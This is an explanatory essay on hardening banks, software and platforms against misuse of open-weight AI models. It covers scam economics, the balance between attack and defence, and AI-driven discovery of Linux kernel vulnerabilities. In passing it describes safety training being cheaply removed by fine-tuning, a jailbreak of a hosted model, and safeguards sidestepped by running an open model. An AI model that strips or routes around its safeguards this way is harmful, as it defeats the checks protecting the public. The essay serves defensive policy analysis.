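# Hardening the targets of AI misuse: software repair, fraud checks and the detection of influence operations when model weights are public

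## Why public model weights shift the defence to the targets

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer who has published the weights cannot patch the copies, watch what people do with them or take them back. If somebody uses a copy to break into networks, defraud bank customers or run fake social media accounts, most of the remaining defence lies with the network, the bank and the platform. Target hardening means making the thing under attack harder, more expensive or less rewarding to attack, without changing the attacker's tools.

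### What a developer loses by publishing

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large survey of the evidence on AI risks. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers who publish a model's weights usually keep the training data and code private, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, avoid the looser term "open source". The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because nobody needs the original data to run the model or train it further. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese; Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models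 is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive only the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), lists what hosting lets a developer do: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who gets access, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes all four abilities, though not all for the same reason.

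Monitoring fails because the requests no longer reach the developer. A company that hosts a model can scan conversations and notice, say, one account asking for the same scam script in forty languages. When someone runs the model on their own machine, the developer has no record to read. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after release developers can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a case of misuse to its source. Banning a user fails because there is no account to close. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military work despite licence terms that prohibited it.

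The filters that screen requests and answers run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with a downloaded model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does come with the download because it is built into the weights, but a small team can undo it cheaply by training the model a bit more. If the developer later finds a weakness and publishes a better version, users can keep running the old one, whereas the operator of a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the safeguards barely hindered the models.

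A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but once it publishes them it can no longer withdraw the model. In June 2026 Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's hosted model Fable. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and its sibling Mythos that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic pulled both models entirely, as the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts. Anthropic could do this because it controlled access to the models. With open weights, the nearest equivalent is for hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but motivated users can look for copies elsewhere.

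Some protection remains when model weights are public. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data before release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as up to ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. The very largest models also need expensive hardware and some expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But data filtering seems unlikely to do much about hacking or fraud, because a model that writes good code has necessarily learned a lot about bad code, and a scam call needs little more than fluent conversation.

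### From the model to the harm: a scam call

Defenders who cannot control a model can still intervene elsewhere on the path to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that path into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. The paper distinguishes capability-modifying interventions, which affect what capabilities exist or who can get them, from adaptation, which reduces the damage while taking the capability and its spread as given. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from adaptations such as building sea walls.

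For example, a company trains a model that can hold a phone conversation in a copied voice (development) and publishes the weights (diffusion). A fraudster downloads the model and uses it to call a retired teacher in her son's voice, asking for money for a lawyer (use). She transfers £4,000 (initial harm). The money goes into a mule account, a bank account that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money, and leaves within the hour. She then cannot afford to replace her boiler that winter (impact).

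The company could have left out the voice copying, or kept the model on its own servers and watched for this sort of thing. Once the weights are public both chances have gone, and what remains is adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues divide by where it interrupts the story:

- *Avoidance* makes the call less likely to happen. Phone companies can block calls that display a faked number, and the police can prosecute enough fraudsters to put others off.
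- *Defence* accepts that the phone will ring and tries to stop the money leaving. The family might agree on a password, or the bank might compare the name she typed with the name on the receiving account and hold the payment for a day.
- *Remedy* accepts that the money has left. Her bank can refund her, and the receiving bank can freeze the mule account before the fraudster empties it.

These defences work the same way whether a voice came from an open-weight model, a hosted one or a human impersonator. This is the main advantage of adaptation when nobody can recall the model. Adaptation also spares legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that capability-modifying measures are often blunt, since removing a model's knowledge of virology to stop a bioterrorist also stops it from helping a medical student with the subject. The problem is at least as bad in software, where thieves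 and maintainers need the same skill to find flaws.

Target hardening is a narrower idea than adaptation. Prosecution is a form of adaptation but not of hardening, because it threatens the attacker and leaves the target unchanged. A refund repays the teacher but lets the fraudster keep the £4,000, so on its own it doesn't make the next call less rewarding. Freezing the account in time lets the teacher recover the money and stops the fraudster from keeping it.

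The framework is a way of generating ideas, and Bernardi and colleagues say they do not vouch for the particular measures they list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence so far on how well such measures work against AI-related harms. Enthusiasm for them has grown all the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for instance, makes societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control after deployment, because preventing misuse of open-weight models is hard. Tse and colleagues go further and make the resilience of the receiving society one of the four things a developer should weigh in deciding how much risk a release may carry, so the safety case for releasing model weights would depend partly on the state of a country's banks and water plants.

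### How long defenders have

Adaptation is usually slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A lot therefore depends on how much warning defenders get before a new AI capability reaches everyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

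The buffer always closes, which Toner explains by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever model is best at the moment. Building the best model gets more expensive every year, so only a few companies can do it and a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models and chips improve. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing; two years later another company, Mosaic, was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Misuse nearly always depends on fixed capabilities. The fraudster in the example only needs a voice that fools one parent.

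The cost of running a model at a given level of skill can also fall quickly. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These are advertised prices, and DeepSeek's model did noticeably worse on AISI's longer simulated attacks, so the ratio is not a general measure of the price difference between open and closed models.

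Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, which already happens to some extent when companies keep their best models private and open equivalents follow later. Researchers can also get better at forecasting, so that preparation starts before the capability fully arrives. For hacking skills, AISI estimates the lag between closed and open models at four to seven months, which leaves little time for any overhaul.

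A head start protects software only if defenders use it to fix flaws. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) applies this idea to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos, its strongest hacking model at the time, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code. The paper supports such head starts but lists three drawbacks: they delay the benefits of new models, make the developer's claims harder to check and create a divide between those with access and those without. It compares a wasted head start to China's experience with Covid-19. Lockdowns held the virus back for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than the mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

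Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. She writes that she does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, amid economic and geopolitical upheaval. Even a single threat could go badly if the operators of critical infrastructure proved very hard to reform, or if somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. This second risk deserves more attention than it gets, because it would shorten the buffer after defenders had planned around what a public model could do at release.

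### Stop the spread or harden the targets?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rather keep dangerous capabilities from reaching terrorists and other rogue actors. They call this nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons, and want governments to track advanced AI chips, companies to guard the weights of their strongest models, and safeguards and identity checks to cover the models that the public can use. They prefer this approach because attackers have the advantage in the areas they fear most. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, and operators of power grids and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because the system cannot stop or because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. But they think frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be much more resilient,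 and they would let a technology spread freely where it favours the defence.

Toner objects that the fixed-capability problem would gradually undermine such a regime. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by monitoring a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

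Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One technical breakthrough that made models cheap to train could break it, and the damage would be worse if no other defences had been built. Resilience spreads the defences across society. Their best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. For years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human can match, and although anybody can download them, they became a standard tool of defence. The comparison is perhaps a little too comforting, because a fuzzer finds a crash and leaves the rest of the attack to a skilled person, while the models in AISI's tests carry out long stretches of a simulated break-in on their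 own. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions caused harm, such as when teenagers knocked major shopping sites offline, and that weakly defended places such as schools and hospitals are at real risk now.

They also explain why governments might choose restriction even where resilience would serve them better. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is not good at any of these. Restriction is easier because it needs only one order from the executive, and it is also satisfying because the burden falls on the AI companies.

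Both sides of the debate over open models cite an incident at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. While investigating an attack on its systems, the company found that the safeguards on commercial hosted models blocked its requests, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. CEPA, a think tank, takes this as a reason to embrace open models, and Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because Hugging Face employs people who can set up a large model during an emergency and most hospitals do not.

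The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to hold back dangerous capabilities indefinitely, yet they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to build resilience. Toner favours short delays for the same purpose, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders time. Özcan and colleagues take a middle position and would have developers publish weights only on credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much restriction a few months' delay justifies, and whether anyone will use that time to strengthen defences.

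Nobody can recall a model that is already public, so the remaining question is which attacks can be offset by hardening the targets. There is little reason to expect the same answer for a browser that updates itself and a water plant that cannot stop for an update, even if attackers use the same model against both. There is even less reason to expect that answer to hold for bank transfers or networks of fake accounts.

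## How much hardening it takes to cancel out a cheaper attack

Most fraud and a lot of hacking is a business, so the damage a public model can do depends largely on how it changes an attacker's profits. Three numbers matter to someone sending out scam messages: the chance that an attempt succeeds (p), the value taken when it does (V) and the cost of making the attempt (c). The average profit per attempt is

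pV − c

and the scam is worth continuing as long as this stays above zero. The total harm to victims, if their losses equal the attacker's takings, is

N × p × V

where N is the number of attempts. A model can lower c, raise p by making messages more convincing, or raise N by letting one person run more attempts. Hardening lowers p or V, or raises whatever part of c the model does not touch.

### A worked example

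In a hypothetical scam, each success brings in £1,000, one attempt in 500 succeeds (p = 0.2%) and each attempt costs £1.50. The takings average £2.00 per attempt, which leaves a profit of £0.50. A defence that stopped a quarter of the successes would remove that profit.

If an open-weight model makes everything ten times cheaper, an attempt costs £0.15 and the profit rises to £1.85. The takings must then fall by 92.5%, from £2.00 to £0.15, before the scam stops paying. The defence can let through only 7.5% of the old successes, down from three-quarters. In general, the defence has to remove a share of the takings equal to 1 − c/pV, a threshold that *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) also derives. As the cost of an attempt approaches zero, the required share approaches 100%.

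Keeping the harm at its old level takes slightly less hardening than ending the profit. A scammer with £1,500 could once afford 1,000 attempts, which would cost victims £2,000. The same money now buys 10,000 attempts, which would cost victims £20,000. Cutting the takings per attempt by 90% would bring the harm back to £2,000, but each attempt would still make a profit of £0.05, so other scammers would have a reason to join in.

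Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use the same multiplication in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate the risk from AI-assisted hacking, but they split N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. No single factor drove the increase in risk across all of them, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Most of their estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and they call the results illustrative. Human experts also estimated one ransomware scenario, and they expected a much larger increase in risk than the language models did. Even so, defenders would probably be wrong to prepare only for more of the same attacks.

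### Costs that the model does not touch

A tenfold saving on the whole cost is unrealistic for most scams. Suppose that £0.30 of the £1.50 cost goes on writing messages and £1.20 on moving the money. A model that makes the writing ten times cheaper then lowers the total only to £1.23.

| Invented case | Cost per attempt | Profit per attempt | Cut in takings that ends the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
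| Before the model | £1.50 | £0.50 | 25% |
| Everything ten times cheaper | £0.15 | £1.85 | 92.5% |
| Only the writing ten times cheaper | £1.23 | £0.77 | 38.5% |

Bank password theft has worked a bit like the last row. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that stealing passwords was easy, but the difficulty of recruiting mules to pass on the money limited the business. A better password-stealing program would therefore not have helped thieves much.

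The timing of the attacker's payments also matters. The table assumes that scammers pay for mule accounts in advance, whether or not anyone falls for the message. If a mule instead keeps £600 of every £1,000 stolen, the average cost per attempt is the same, but a blocked attempt costs the scammer only the £0.03 message. A defence would then have to stop about 96% of otherwise successful attempts to end the profit. Raising the mule's fee from £600 to £985 would also end it, without blocking anything. Once messages are nearly free, it may be better to raise the cost of the remaining expensive stage than to try to block every attempt.

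Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind look for such stages in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Borrowing from the measurement of inflation, they propose a "basket" of typical attacks whose costs researchers would re-estimate as AI improves. To build it, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, skill or money. AI might ease some of these bottlenecks. The paper gives the example of finding an unknown flaw, which could take an expert months but might take far less time with AI.

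Attackers also have costs before the first attempt. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and working out how to use it. This initial cost has protected unpopular software at no expense to its makers. An application with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers preferred the popular one. A hypothetical attack that costs £20,000 to develop and earns £5 per victim needs 4,000 victims to break even. If the development cost falls to £2,000, it needs only 400, so unpopular software could lose this protection.

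The same paper gives an example of a model raising V. The researchers searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords, and a language model found about twice as many as a conventional tool. The model cost $60 to $100 and the tool cost $1.50, so a model can make an attack more lucrative without making it cheaper. Those are 2025 prices, and the researchers expected them to fall.

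### Why most possible attacks do not happen

Most people are careless about security, yet few seem to come to much harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) cite a survey in which 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password. They argue that attackers leave most careless users alone because attacking them is unprofitable on average.

A customer who protects $100 in the bank with her dog's name is safe if thieves don't know which customers do this and too few do it to make the attack worthwhile. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, a thief gets into one account per million tried, and the $100 has to cover the cost of the 999,999 failed attempts. If a hundred thieves try the same attack, they have to share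 the $100.

A bank's own fraud checks have an advantage over the customer's precautions. In Florêncio and Herley's formula, these checks reduce the takings from every kind of attack by the same proportion, whether the thief guessed the password or tricked the customer into revealing it. The customer has to divide her effort among all the ways someone might attack her.

Scammers also waste effort on people who never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats these people as false positives. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a laborious correspondence. An absurd story about West African millions puts off anyone who would see through the scam later, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. If 1% of targets would eventually pay, pursuing everybody is worthwhile only if the net gain from each payer is at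 least 99 times the cost of a failed attempt.

A model that can handle the correspondence makes each failure cost the scammer less. If a failure costs a tenth as much, the scammer can break even when only one target in a thousand pays, and can afford a more believable story that draws in more people. Herley suggested adding decoys, such as people who reply only to waste the scammer's time. In one of his calculations, making real victims ten times rarer among the targets cut the number of successful attacks about 24-fold, because the scammer also had to be choosier about whom to attack. But decoys work by wasting the attacker's effort, so they would do much less against a scammer whose replies cost almost nothing.

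*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* draws a related distinction between attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach and attacks that need work on each victim. Attacks that needed this work used to reach far fewer people. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to remove much of this trade-off by tailoring attacks to very many victims at once. The older research explains well why there were so few attacks, but much of the protection it describes came from the cost of human labour, which language models lower. A bank's fraud check doesn't depend on the attacker's labour being expensive, but it has to catch more attempts when they are cheap.

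### When both sides have better tools

So far we have assumed that only the attacker has a model. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. Their example is zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and a program's maintainers do not. On average, the number of zero-days attackers have equals the number of flaws they have found times the share that the defenders have missed.

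Suppose a program has ten flaws and the two sides search independently. If each side finds two, attackers can expect an average of 1.6 zero-days, meaning flaws they have found and defenders have not. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It then falls, to 1.6 when each side finds eight and to zero when the defenders find all ten. Giving both sides better tools therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

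This pattern appears if four conditions hold. Fully protecting any one point stops attacks there, and the defender can eventually protect every point fully. Until then, there are gaps the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole achieves something if it gets through one gap and nothing if it fails everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever fire enough interceptors to cover every path a missile might take, so a missile build-up on both sides may always favour the attacker. They leave phishing to future work. Protecting every person from every persuasive message seems hopeless, but a bank can check every payment, so whether the pattern appears for scams may depend on whether defenders screen messages or payments.

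The zero-day calculation also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which makes defence look easier than it is because programmers keep writing code. But if both sides use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defence. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to fix it and get the fix onto people's machines.

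The most doubtful assumption may be that defenders keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Having access to the same model as attackers does not help a company that never runs it. If attackers find eight of the ten flaws while the maintainers find two, the attackers can expect to have 6.4 zero-days.

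Attackers may also respond to stronger defences by spending more on AI. In the economic model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers use AI partly to make existing defences less effective, and they gain more from doing so when the defender has invested more. A defence that removes 92.5% of a scammer's takings this year may therefore remove less next year.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

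State-backed attackers may want secrets or disruption instead of money, and for them one success may be worth thousands of failures. The profit formula is a poor guide to what such attackers will do, and Florêncio and Herley exclude them from their analysis.

A spy in the same invented example has £1,500 and needs to get in only once. At the original cost and success rate, that buys 1,000 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one success. If each attempt becomes ten times cheaper and the defence cuts the success rate by 92.5%, to 0.015%, the spy can make 10,000 attempts and still has a 78% chance of getting in, even though the same hardening put the scammer out of business. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to them, though a defender who noticed the first few thousand failures could try to stop the rest.

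Hardening the known routes can also encourage the most capable attackers to look for new ones. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model of attacks on mobile networks. In the model, making existing routes less profitable drives out ordinary attackers but gives the rest more to gain from paying to develop a new route. AI can make that development cheaper.

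### Four tests for hardening against a released model

The calculations suggest four questions to ask about a target before relying on hardening to make up for weights that nobody can recall.

1. *Must the attack pass a point that the defender controls?* A check at such a point reduces the takings from many versions of an attack, including some that the defender hasn't thought of. A thief who wants money from a bank account has to get a payment past the bank. If there is an easy way round, hardening may only move the attack elsewhere.

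2. *Can the defence be in place before the capability spreads?* When both sides start searching for flaws together, attackers benefit first, so defenders need a head start. The few months' lag that AISI estimates for hacking may be enough to scan and repair a well-maintained program, but probably not to replace the control equipment in a water plant.

3. *Does the defender learn of failures?* Scammers find out quickly whether an attempt worked, because the money either arrives or doesn't. A bank hears from many of the customers who lose money and can adjust its checks. An organisation that loses documents to a spy may not find out for years, and meanwhile has no way of knowing whether its defences stop 90% of attempts or 10%. Herley observes that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide. Attacks that a model has tailored to each victim may be harder to spot.

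4. *Can anyone reverse the harm or cap it?* This lowers V, which reduces how much the other defences have to do. In the example with the tenfold saving, recovering half of the stolen money from the scammer would mean that the success rate had to fall by 85% instead of 92.5%. A cap is also useful against an attacker who needs only one success, because it limits how much that success can achieve. A bank can set a transfer limit, and a company can keep its most sensitive files on separate systems, but nobody can make a stolen medical record secret again.

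## Finding and repairing software flaws with the models attackers also have

Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day calculation leaves out the work of repairing flaws, which AI has sped up much less than the work of finding them. In October 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. In about 30 hours it confirmed 948 separate flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Running the model and analysing the results took ten days, by the end of which the kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws.

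### From source code to an accepted fix

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* splits the work among groups of AI agents, which are copies of a model that can run programs and act on the results. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, so the first step is deciding where to look. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes "scout" agents that picked out the parts most worth auditing and "analyst" agents that read those parts and flagged suspicious logic.

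A flagged flaw may not be real, so triage agents tried to trigger each one on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without harming anyone. They reproduced 1,724 of the 2,308 proposed flaws, or about three-quarters, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

Many real flaws are harmless in practice, so the next step is to judge how severe each one is. OpenAI's agents did this by trying to write a working exploit for each flaw on a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on. They produced 1,169 exploits, and after comparing variants and the fixes they needed, OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. An attacker must already have some access to the machine to use any of them. A working exploit is very good evidence that a flaw matters, but a failure to write one is much weaker evidence that the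 flaw is harmless. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, warns that defenders who keep only the flaws with working exploits will discard some real ones.

The system then wrote a candidate patch for each flaw. Rerunning the exploit shows whether the patch blocks it, and running the project's existing tests can show whether the patch broke anything else. A patch can pass both checks and still be wrong, because it may block one route to the flaw and leave another open.

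OpenAI's researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them, and some of the reports went through a programme in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check AI findings by hand. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, these engineers reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with what the project says it protects against, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write patches in the style preferred by the maintainers, the people responsible for the project's code. The maintainers then decide which patches to accept.

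| Stage of the Linux run | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws proposed | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities with a candidate patch | 948 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed in the kernel after ten days | 61 |

The computing cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,280 per vulnerability, not counting the time of everyone who reviewed the results. Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, reports that the same findings would have earned between $18.9 million and $66.3 million from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The cost per vulnerability is also falling quickly. In July, a similar OpenAI run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 vulnerabilities for $513,690, or about $3,090 each.

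Some headlines said OpenAI had patched nearly 1,000 flaws, but they counted candidate patches as accepted ones. Besides the 61 fixed vulnerabilities, Radar Digital counts 43 with patches in preparation and 299 under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, 545 of the 948 were in none of them. The counts also include work that kernel developers did independently of OpenAI, so maintainers had accepted at most 61 of OpenAI's own patches, about 6%. The maintainers don't deserve all the blame for the delay. OpenAI had sent them hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious, and was still working through the others with its partners.

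The same caution applies to Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Mythos. Anthropic says the project has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but software gets safer only as people confirm, report and fix them. If repairs trail discoveries as they did in the Linux run, most of these vulnerabilities are still unfixed.

### Whether a downloadable model is enough

Few defenders can get early access to the strongest closed models, so it matters how well they can do with models anyone can download. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this in April 2026 on flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. Fort has a stake in the result because he works at AISLE, a company that finds and fixes flaws with a mixture of models.

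The best-known test used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, only the function that contained the flaw, told them that some of the data came from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

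After a reader pointed out that one of these models also reported a flaw in the repaired code, Fort tested six of them three times on each version. They were right in all 18 tests of the flawed version but in only 6 of the 18 tests of the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired code every time. The others mostly gave false reasons why it was still dangerous.

A false alarm rate of two-thirds would make a scanner useless on its own. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 6,670 warnings, of which 6,660 were wrong. Recently repaired code is probably harder to judge than average because it closely resembles the broken version, and the prompts may have encouraged the models to find something. But even a false alarm rate of 1% would give about 100 wrong warnings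 for the ten right ones. This is why OpenAI's system had to trigger each flaw instead of relying on the analyst agents' reports.

Semgrep made the search harder by giving three leading closed models and two open ones the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, and another whole file containing a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Each model had eight attempts at each file. The models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of the 80 attempts. When Semgrep narrowed the FreeBSD test to the flawed function, all three closed models found the flaw every time, and the better open model, Qwen 3.6-plus, found it in seven of eight attempts.

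Semgrep complains that AISLE's prompts gave the answer away. Fort replies, in effect, that a good system would have isolated the right code before asking, and that most of the value comes from the system around the model. That fairly describes what the scout agents do, but Fort's test assumed the code had already been isolated, so it could not show whether cheap models can search a whole project.

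Later evidence suggests that open-weight models can find software flaws. Z.ai reported that its open-weight GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, or about nine per project. TechSpot (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them were critical, including some in the Linux kernel. A hospital's software supplier can therefore look for flaws without an invitation from Anthropic, and so can anyone planning to attack the hospital.

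Stronger models still find more flaws, but models seem to miss different ones, so a defender with the strongest model has a reason to run the others too. Given the whole OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight attempts and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 never did. On the FreeBSD file, Opus mentioned the right function seven times, though only after a wrong first answer, and Qwen did so once. Code that one model has passed may therefore still contain flaws that an attacker's model would find. Running the popular open-weight models over one's own code costs little and shows which flaws an attacker would find first.

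### What reaches the maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, often in the evenings. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) gives an insider's account of how AI tools have changed this work at Gentoo, a version of Linux. People who would never have looked for flaws before now report whatever a chatbot tells them. Some of these reports are nonsense, but the valid ones are tiring too, because somebody must decide how serious each flaw is and whether the proposed fix works without breaking anything else.

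It is often unclear how severe a flaw is. Górny's examples include inputs that make a program run very slowly, which may be a serious problem for a public website but not for a tool that one person runs on a laptop. By the time the maintainer has considered the report, the flaw may already have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with an alarming score. Automated scanners then warn the software's users, who write to the maintainer.

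Invalid reports slow repairs by taking up time that maintainers would otherwise spend on valid ones. Suppose a maintainer can look into ten reports a week and receives ten, eight of which describe real flaws. If people start sending 30 more each week that are plausible but wrong, and she takes them all in random order, she will get to only two of the eight real flaws on average. Repairs fall by three-quarters even though people are finding as many flaws as before. A bad report costs a few cents and takes a minute to write, so there is little to limit how many arrive. Bug bounties make this worse by paying for the occasional report that turns out to be valid. Fort says that invalid reports ended the bounty for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and Górny says that nearly all other bounties have ended the same way.

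The Linux kernel has more help than most projects because companies pay many of its developers, but it is struggling too. TechSpot reports that each release fixed about 500 CVEs for several years, and that the number has risen to nearly 2,000. In Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, maintainers call themselves "completely overwhelmed". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that one of them, Lorenzo Stoakes of the chip designer Arm, announced in November that he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. He said AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review".

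Attaching a patch to every report doesn't solve the problem, because Stoakes was complaining about patches. A patch saves the maintainer from writing the fix, but someone who understands the code still has to review it. If a patch takes an hour to review and a model can write a thousand overnight, review limits the speed of the whole process. The money has mostly gone to finding flaws and writing patches rather than to review. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

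The best way to spare maintainers work is probably to catch flaws before they get into the software. AISLE's tool checks proposed changes to curl and to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. When it catches a flaw, the person who wrote the change can correct it while the code is still fresh. The flaw needs no CVE or public announcement, and users don't have to install an update. This helps keep new flaws out but doesn't fix old ones, such as those that have been in the code for 27 years.

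### Who gains when both sides have the same model

Defenders have some advantages. They can scan code before they publish it, while attackers have to wait for its release. They also have the project's tests and know what the code is supposed to do. A company that keeps its source code private can let its model read code that outsiders can't see, although Linux and other open-source projects don't have this advantage. One repair also protects everyone who installs it from any attacker who would exploit that flaw, so a $1.2 million search is cheap if the whole world shares the result.

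For a short time the models helped defenders more than attackers, because they could find flaws but rarely exploit them. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. Defenders would be unwise to count on another period in which models are much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

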